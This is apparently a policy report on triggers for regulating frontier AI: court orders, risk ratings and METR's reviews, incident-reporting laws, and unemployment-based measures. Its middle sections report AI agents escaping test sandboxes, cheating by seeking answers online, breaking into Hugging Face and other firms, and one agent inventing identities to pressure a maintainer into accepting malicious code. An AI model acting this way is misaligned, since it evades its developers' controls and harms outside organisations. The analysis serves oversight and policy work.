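To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

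What could the department show a judge before anyone had been hurt? The answer differs for each of the three dangers:

- **Cyberattacks.** Testers could demonstrate that the model breaks into a replica of a hospital group's network in an afternoon, and that its safeguards don't stop a stranger from using it to do so. That would prove the ability. To prove that harm was imminent, the department would probably also need signs that somebody was about to attack, such as intercepted messages or a series of failed attempts.
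- **Loss of control.** The Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Breaches like these are strong evidence that a model can act outside its developer's control, although a judge would have to infer a billion-dollar harm from much smaller ones.
- **Biological weapons.** Nobody can safely run the full test, and a terrorist might need months or years to build the weapon. The harm wouldn't be imminent on the day of the model's release, even if the release made it much likelier. By the time an attack was imminent, the terrorist might already have learned everything the model could teach.

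A court order would also come too late for a model whose weights the developer had already published, since nobody can recall the copies. Casper expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

A serious argument for involving a court is that a judge can protect a company from an arbitrary or political order. This matters to Anthropic after the government shut down its models in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

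A drafter could keep the judge and change what the government has to prove. For example, the law could presume that a risk is serious enough to block a model if an accredited tester finds that the model exceeds a named capability line and its safeguards fail a named test. The developer could then try to persuade the judge otherwise. The government would have to prove two measurable facts, and nobody would have to predict the date of an attack.

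### Anthropic's "low" rating

Companies already estimate risk, usually in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developer's intentions where they could do great damage) from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A rule with its line between those two ratings would have depended on a judgement the company itself considered close.

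Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, though each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they don't share a flaw. But a model that could tell when it was being tested might have misled Anthropic in several of them at once, and the company lists such awareness among the report's limitations.

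METR reviewed the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

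The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but the company redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A drafter needs to know why a rating is low. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the rating might still hold for a somewhat more capable model, but if the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes less reliable with every improvement. Anthropic's rating covered its models as of July, and the company has released stronger ones since. A rule that relies on such a rating should make it expire when the next model arrives.

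METR had raised similar doubts earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned the strength of the reasoning and the sensitivity of the alignment tests in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

By November, there was a clear gap between the models' estimated risk and their capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rule triggered by the risk rating would not have taken effect, while one triggered by the early warning threshold might have.

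### Turning a risk limit into a capability line

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk limits, use them to help decide where to set capability lines, and for now base their decisions mainly on those lines. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide which new requirements power plants need.

Working backwards through the invented estimate shows where the capability line would go. The limit is 1 percentage point, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 9 if the errors are independent. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, recommend a margin of safety for such uncertainty, so the best guess should stay below one ninth of the limit, or about 0.11 percentage points. The three steps other than the attack's success multiply to 0.6 percent, so the line belongs where the model would turn about 18.5 percent of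 failed attacks into successful ones. Testers can estimate that share by staging attacks on replica networks with and without the model.

The model in the example is over that line, at 30 percent. Its developer could strengthen the safeguards until a gang's chance of getting past them fell from 20 percent to 12 percent. That would lower the best guess to just under 0.11 percent.

The margin for error matters as much as the limit. If the errors are fully correlated, the best estimate of risk has to stay below 1/81 of a percentage point, and the capability line falls from 18.5 percent to about 2 percent. Almost any model useful to a hacker would cross that line.

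Because the arithmetic is so sensitive, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wouldn't base any decision on it alone. They suggest that a company whose estimate exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, or test the model more thoroughly. They would give risk estimates a more direct role as the estimates become more reliable, and they want companies and regulators to improve them by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm.

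## Setting a line on reported incidents and harm

An incident trigger doesn't require estimating how likely a harm is, because something has already gone wrong when it fires. People still have to notice the event, trace it to an AI system and tell an authority that can act. In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that the state's incident-reporting law didn't apply.

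### From an event to a response

For an incident to trigger a rule, the rule's definition has to cover it, and someone has to detect it, attribute it to an AI system and report it to an authority. Each step loses some cases. If the definition covers 80 percent of the incidents that matter, and detection, attribution and reporting each succeed 80 percent of the time, the authority learns of about 41 percent of them (0.8^4).

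California's SB 53 shows how much a definition can leave out. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, by the law's standard of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm.
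- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, which is a very high bar for a duty that burdens a developer so little. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

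The laws differ more in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours, and that period can start earlier, once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | What the authority does next |
|---|---|---|---|
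| SB 53 (California) | The four kinds above | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reviews the report and publishes an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York), in force from January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reviews the report and publishes a yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | May investigate and, under separate powers, restrict or withdraw the model |

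None of these laws requires a developer to stop, delay or change anything because an incident has occurred. They set a measure and a line, but crossing the line requires only a report.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after an AI system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the department to reconsider an order, but it would stay in force in the meantime, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. A proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents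 criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment it had meant to seal from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents tried to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. On 8 July they began to reach the internet through an unknown flaw in an internal service. They targeted Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the answers, and broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July.

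Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts and connected several of them. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

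The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find the stolen credentials until 20 July, when it was following up an alert about other activity by its agents. The credentials matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Attribution therefore took a week from the end of the break-in, even though OpenAI had the records of its agents' actions.

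That announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

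In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it thought the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an incident of its own on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out to get online. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

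At a hearing in August, an official from the California office that receives incident reports said that OpenAI's break-out "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and that OpenAI hadn't designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

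Their main criticism is that a developer often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would have developers report surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. The narrow definitions would apply only to more burdensome duties. This division is sensible, since a false alarm does little damage if the developer only has to write one short report.

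### What followed and what the incidents caused

The clearest effects of the break-outs were inside the companies. OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and five days later stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking. Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts in its review.

OpenAI also reversed its position on regulation. It had opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. A month after the break-out, it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request was almost certainly a response to the incident, because it would close the gap the incident had exposed. A cynical explanation is that it also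 let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models were. The company didn't say whether it would monitor models in training if the law didn't change.

The break-outs' influence on lawmakers is harder to judge. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the break-out. But the draft published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so the break-out can't have caused the bill, though it probably brought it much more attention. The sponsors also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

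In September, three state legislators who had worked on AI laws called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact, KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Ten members of the House used the same phrase that month when they asked House leaders to take up AI legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

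For other measures, the evidence that the incidents led to them is mostly timing and subject matter. The headline of Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) ties a House bill on security standards to the Hugging Face breach. The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with the same kind of event, and Hawley was already leading an investigation into the breach, so a connection is likely. The sponsors of two California laws on independent AI audits didn't mention the break-outs in their statements in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The fact that Newsom signed those laws in September doesn't by itself show that the incidents caused them.

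Some of the strongest government action came before anyone outside OpenAI knew of a break-out. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models because of what the models could do (Roll Call, 2026). President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing that month, after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed many policymakers, though he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News.

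OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model in August because the model had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability (Fortune, 2026). But this was less than a month after the break-out, which may have made OpenAI more cautious.

Governments sometimes act before anyone is harmed. The Commerce Department could act quickly in June because it already had the power to impose export controls, while legislators who wanted to respond to the break-outs had to pass new laws. The speed of the response may have depended more on the powers available than on whether the evidence was an incident or a capability.

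### Why the counts can't be compared

Anthropic's first review found 3 incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six. By these rates, the agents in AISI's test look about 7,300 times as dangerous as those in Anthropic's review.

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Anthropic's 3 incidents took place over 6 runs, and AISI's 19 actions took place over 10 runs. If we count runs with at least one violation for both, the gap falls to a factor of about 1,900.

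The tests were also very different. AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, while Anthropic had intended to keep its models offline. AISI's task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

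The choice of denominator can greatly change a rate. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The number of known incidents had risen by a third, but the apparent rate had fallen by a factor of about 2,600 with no change in the models' behaviour. A drafter who wants to set a line on a rate should therefore specify the test, the access that agents get, and what counts as one incident.

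### What a clean record allows

Even a count of zero can mislead. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials cleanly is (1 − p)^n. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if no incidents occur in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without an incident.

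Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, misbehaving in 9 of its 43 runs. The rest came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Five other models had no recorded violations, but they were run only 44 times in total, or about nine times each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have no violations in nine independent runs about 12 percent of the time, so the test is weak evidence that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

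The rule of three also assumes that reviewers catch every event. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean trials are consistent with a rate of up to 2 percent. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents.

### What an incident can and can't prove

One confirmed incident proves that something can happen. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California called the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. After July 2026, it was much harder to say that about an AI agent breaking into a company on its own. A legislator can understand a break-in without knowing how a capability index works, and nobody needs a risk model to establish that it occurred.

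People can still argue about what an incident means. In September, after several companies had disclosed break-outs, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Anthropic changed its explanation of the same transcripts within two months. It is therefore safer to base a trigger on what a model did, such as entering another organisation's systems without permission, than on whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

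The number of known incidents also depends heavily on who looks for them. Anthropic's oldest case dated from January, but nobody found it until August. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to another incident, the hijacking of a German website in May. A rule with a threshold of four break-outs in a year would have been triggered in the summer of 2026 mainly because companies had started searching. Requiring every developer to run the same search would make the counts more useful, though a developer that expects penalties has less reason to search well.

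Outside investigators can help only if they get enough access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine its agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. An authority that relied on their report would learn a good deal about the agents but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

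Vivid incidents can also seem more serious than they are. AISI's case is easy to remember because an agent invented people and used them to pressure a stranger, but AISI found no resulting harm. One of Anthropic's cases is less memorable but involved real harm. Claude used basic techniques to get into a company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its live data. A drafter can limit this problem by defining the line by money lost, records exposed or people hurt.

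### Near misses as early warnings

The obvious objection to an incident trigger is that it fires too late for somebody. The best reply is that large incidents often have smaller ones before them, and a rule can act on those. OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems noticed several signs of trouble before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Warning before 11 July |
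|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | 46 days |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the company's internal research network | 14 days |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of an internal service | 6 days |

Any of these would have given enough warning, because stopping a test takes hours or days. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs, but on 27 June the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the flaw the agents had used, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were getting out through another flaw.

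OpenAI had closed the route the agents used to get out but had not addressed why they were looking for one. In its own analysis, OpenAI attributes the attempts to a combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew others away from their assigned work. A near-miss rule should require the developer to find out why the agents tried to get out before restarting the test.

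Warning signs are easy to identify after an incident, but a rule has to work without hindsight. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Those flags led it to four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flags. A signal that common can reasonably trigger an automated check, which is how Anthropic used it, but not a pause in work. Agents taking administrator control of a company's own systems should be rare enough to justify a pause.

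Small incidents are also a warning of large ones only if both have the same cause. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe. But most personal injuries come from accidents like falls and vehicle collisions, and preventing those does little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, break-outs can be a warning of a more serious loss of control, but they reveal very little about whether a terrorist could use a model to build a biological weapon.

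A near-miss rule also has to cover events inside the company. OpenAI requested a change to SB 53 that concerns conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own service between late June and early July might not have qualified under that change, even though it came days before the attack on Hugging Face.

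## Setting a line on jobs and local economic effects

An observed trigger suits job losses better than escaped AI agents, because governments already measure unemployment every month and money can repair much of the harm even if it arrives a little late. But national figures can hide severe job losses in one city, they don't show whether AI was responsible, and US programmes that rely on them have often responded late.

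### What the proposals would measure

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that ties US government responses to the unemployment rate. Anthropic chose this rate as the primary trigger because people widely understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly captures the health of the labour market.

The first of its three tiers, near 5 percent, corresponds to roughly normal times, so its measures would start now. One of them is an investment account for every American, which has to start early because the money needs years to grow. At the second tier, near 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules on how fast companies replace workers, as long as the rules applied to every company. The third tier begins above "historical peaks", which the framework doesn't define. US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933, so a drafter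 would have to choose which peak to use.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August, would tax AI companies from the start and raise the rate as unemployment rises. The tax would start at 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of revenue from AI services and certain related transactions, whichever brings in more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher of the two stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. The money would pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

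The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, according to PolicyRisk's summary of it, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Unlike the headline rate, U-4 also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none. Suppose 8 million people in a workforce of 160 million are unemployed, and 1 million of them give up looking for that reason. The headline rate falls from 5 percent to 4.4 percent although nobody has found work, while U-4 stays at 5 percent.

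Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he says any of three changes could activate it: a sustained decline in labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth. He wants it to depend on "real-world conditions, not political discretion", but he gives no numbers, so politicians would still have to decide what counts as sustained or rapid. Participation also falls as a population ages. A clause could avoid that by counting only people aged 25 to 54, but that would leave out most new graduates.

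Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Wyden have proposed simpler lines. Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*, relays a report on Schatz's draft, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes Wyden's bill.

| Proposal | Measure | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | National unemployment | About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants |
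| Anthropic, second tier | National unemployment | About 10% | Longer benefits, more retraining, rules on the pace of job replacement |
| Anthropic, third tier | National unemployment | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support; possibly new taxes and a universal basic income |
| Casar | U-4 | 5% | The AI tax rises above its starting rates |
| Bores | Participation, wages in affected sectors, or AI-driven productivity without matching job growth | None given | Direct payments, training, funding for AI oversight |
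| Schatz | National unemployment | Above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | An automatic response across the whole government |
| Wyden | Unemployment | 8.5% | 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, double the usual maximum |

Casar's sliding rate has the advantage of being less sensitive to small data revisions than a single step. If statisticians revise unemployment by a tenth of a point, Casar's tax changes slightly, but Wyden's longer benefits could switch on or off. A weakness of Casar's bill is that it would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and mass unemployment might well count as one.

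### Losses that a national average hides

Suppose a metropolitan area with 500,000 workers loses 50,000 jobs, and everyone who lost a job stays in the area and looks for work. Local unemployment rises by 10 points, perhaps from 5 percent to 15. In a national workforce of 160 million, the same losses raise unemployment by about 0.03 points. The government publishes the headline rate to one decimal place, so the change might not show up. Sixteen such cities would raise national unemployment by half a point, and 160 would raise it from 5 percent to Anthropic's second tier.

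The harm from job losses also depends on where they happen. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment benefits in some states, including Florida and Arizona, replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Florida also stops paying after 12 weeks, while most states pay for up to 26.

A drafter could instead set a line on local unemployment, or let each area choose its own line, as some communities do for floods. But local figures are noisier. If a survey reaches 1,000 workers in an area with 5 percent unemployment, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.4 points. A rule triggered by a local rise of half a point would often be triggered by chance. Requiring a rise of 5 points would make this rare and still catch the city in the example.

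Counting claims for unemployment benefits avoids the sampling error. California has a public tracker of AI-related unemployment that uses these claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). But Equitable Growth reports that claims in 2026 haven't risen with unemployment. It also reports that in 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people hadn't applied. Many new graduates can't claim because they haven't earned enough, so a line on claims would miss many of the workers AI may be affecting first.

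### Whether AI caused the loss

Unemployment can reach 10 percent because of AI, a banking crisis or a pandemic, and the rate alone doesn't show which. How much the cause matters depends on what the rule does. A rule that extends benefits can ignore the cause, because someone who has lost a job needs an income either way. A tax on AI companies is harder to justify if AI didn't cause the unemployment. If Casar's bill had been law in 2009, its tax rate would have risen because of a housing crash.

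Requiring proof of cause has its own problems. From 1962, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped workers who could show that imports or offshoring had contributed to their job loss. Dunn, a Harvard law student who proposes a similar programme for AI, notes that critics objected that eligibility was limited and that help came only after the damage. Congress let the programme expire in 2022.

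New York asks employers whether automation contributed to large layoffs. A company with at least 50 employees must give the state 90 days' notice of a layoff that affects a third of its workforce or at least 250 people at one site. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

In the first year, more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed layoff notices in New York, and none ticked the box citing AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports this, with confirmation from the state's labour department. A benefit limited to workers whose employers ticked the box would have helped nobody that year.

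Companies might leave the box blank because admitting to replacing people with machines can damage their reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* observes. The answer can also be unclear, because companies may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and a manager who cuts a department may have several reasons. Some of AI's effect does not appear on the form at all, since a company that stops hiring has no layoff to report.

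Employers' public announcements give much higher figures than New York's. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. Those cuts were 21 percent of the total. These figures could be too high, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating than that its sales are weak, while New York's are probably too low. Since one source gives 21 percent and the other zero, neither is a safe basis for a line.

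Starting in January 2027, California will require more detail. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) explains that if AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must report the number of jobs affected, the tasks to be automated and the type of technology to be used. The employer still decides what counts as a substantial part. The state will publish totals every quarter.

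The annual reports in New York's pending bill would cover more of the effect, because employers would also have to estimate how many positions they left unfilled and how many workers' hours they cut due to AI. The governor had not signed the bill as of late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews similar bills in Congress, treats it as an open question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

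### Why Extended Benefits fires late

The United States already has an automatic unemployment trigger. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has added 13 or 20 weeks of payments when a state's unemployment rate passes a line set in law. The line can apply to total unemployment or to insured unemployment, which covers only people claiming benefits.

The programme's lines are high, and states can opt out of the less strict ones. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national unemployment rate didn't cross the 6.5 percent line until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. Anyone who had already been out of work for months when the recession began could have run out of benefits well before then. Equitable Growth counts nine times that Congress has passed temporary expansions because the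 automatic programme did so little.

Anthropic's second tier would have started even later, because unemployment didn't reach 10 percent until October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended. Paying the money also takes time. Anthropic points out that many states run their benefits on old computer systems and took months to start emergency extensions during the pandemic.

A faster trigger would respond to a change in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm found that a rise of half a percentage point in the three-month average, measured from its low over the previous 12 months, is a good sign of a national recession. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, a bill on unemployment insurance, includes a national trigger of this kind. If unemployment starts at 4 percent and climbs a quarter of a point each month, the three-month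 average is up half a point after three months, while the monthly rate takes ten months to reach 6.5 percent.

Sahm's rule works well for recessions, which are usually sudden, but it could fail for a slow change. If AI raised unemployment by 0.04 points a month, the rate would never be half a point above its 12-month low, so the rule would not be triggered even after five years, when unemployment would have risen by 2.4 points. The rule would also switch off if unemployment jumped to 9 percent and stayed there, because after about a year the 12-month low would be 9 percent too. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. To cover a lasting fall, a drafter also needs to set a line for the unemployment rate itself.

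### Simulating automatic triggers

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on a simulated population. Their model follows individuals week by week as they move between jobs, temporary layoffs and unemployment, or leave the labour force, at rates that match official statistics. The simulation covered 2001 to 2015, which included two recessions and their aftermath.

The economists first compared national and state versions of Sahm's rule. In the six months after the national version fired, state unemployment rose by at least another percentage point in about half of cases, and it never fell. The state versions often fired just before unemployment levelled off or dropped, whether they required a rise of half a point or a full point. This is partly because the first estimates of state unemployment contain errors that statisticians later correct. These errors have changed how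 long people could claim benefits, and Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis used them as a natural experiment in *The limited macroeconomic effects of unemployment benefit extensions*.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues preferred the national version because it missed few of the steep rises that the state versions caught. That is reasonable for recessions, which tend to hit most states at around the same time. Their reasoning gives much weaker support for a national trigger on AI, because AI's effects could be concentrated in places like the city that lost 50,000 jobs.

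They then simulated 18 rules, which combined three choices:

- **The early trigger.** When Sahm's national rule fires, the unemployed get 0, 26 or 52 extra weeks of benefits, available for six months.
- **The lines on state unemployment.** A one-tier rule adds 26 weeks at 6.5 percent. A three-tier rule adds 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. A four-tier rule also adds 13 weeks at 5.5 percent.
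- **The ending.** When unemployment falls back below a line, people either lose their remaining weeks at once or keep some or all of them.

With the early trigger, the average extra week of benefits went to someone in a healthier labour market, with lower unemployment and more vacancies per unemployed person, under every combination of tiers and endings. The early trigger can fire when unemployment is very low and has only started to rise.

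Congress's improvised extensions in the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions covered about as many weeks as the four-tier rule without an early trigger, or the three-tier rule with a 26-week early trigger. For the same total cost, Congress put more of those weeks into weak labour markets than the automatic rules did. Replacing the improvised extensions with a typical automatic rule would have cost almost nothing extra.

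These results weaken the argument that Congress needs automatic rules because it acts too late. They don't show that early triggers are a mistake, since a rule designed to pay people before unemployment gets high will do badly on a test that gives higher scores for paying them once it is high. Early payments can still help people cover rent if their benefits run out in the second month of a recession.

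A better argument for automatic rules is that people can plan around them. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again in early 2021, and in January 2014 the potential extra weeks of benefits fell from 67 to none. MIT News quotes Gruber as saying that this kind of uncertainty harms people, and that automatic triggers would resolve it at little extra cost.

Congress's record may also be a poor guide to what it would do about AI. Legislators know what a recession looks like, but AI could raise unemployment while the economy grew quickly, as Anthropic imagines in its third tier. They might then argue for much longer about whether there was an emergency. And the simulation covers only benefit payments, which a government can start within months. It doesn't justify waiting for high unemployment before starting investment accounts or retraining, which take years to produce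 results.

### Earlier signs than the headline rate

Hiring may change before unemployment does, because a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili's July 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites two studies that found signs of weaker job entry among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. Neither study found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

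Palagashvili, a labour economist, doubts that this evidence establishes AI as the main cause. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and employment has also weakened among young people in jobs with little exposure. A drafter could partly allow for this by setting the line on the difference between the two groups' falls in employment. If young people's employment fell by 8 percent in exposed occupations and by 5 percent in the rest, only the 3-point difference would count. That would remove the effect of a general slump, but not the effect of, for example, higher interest rates that hit software companies harder.

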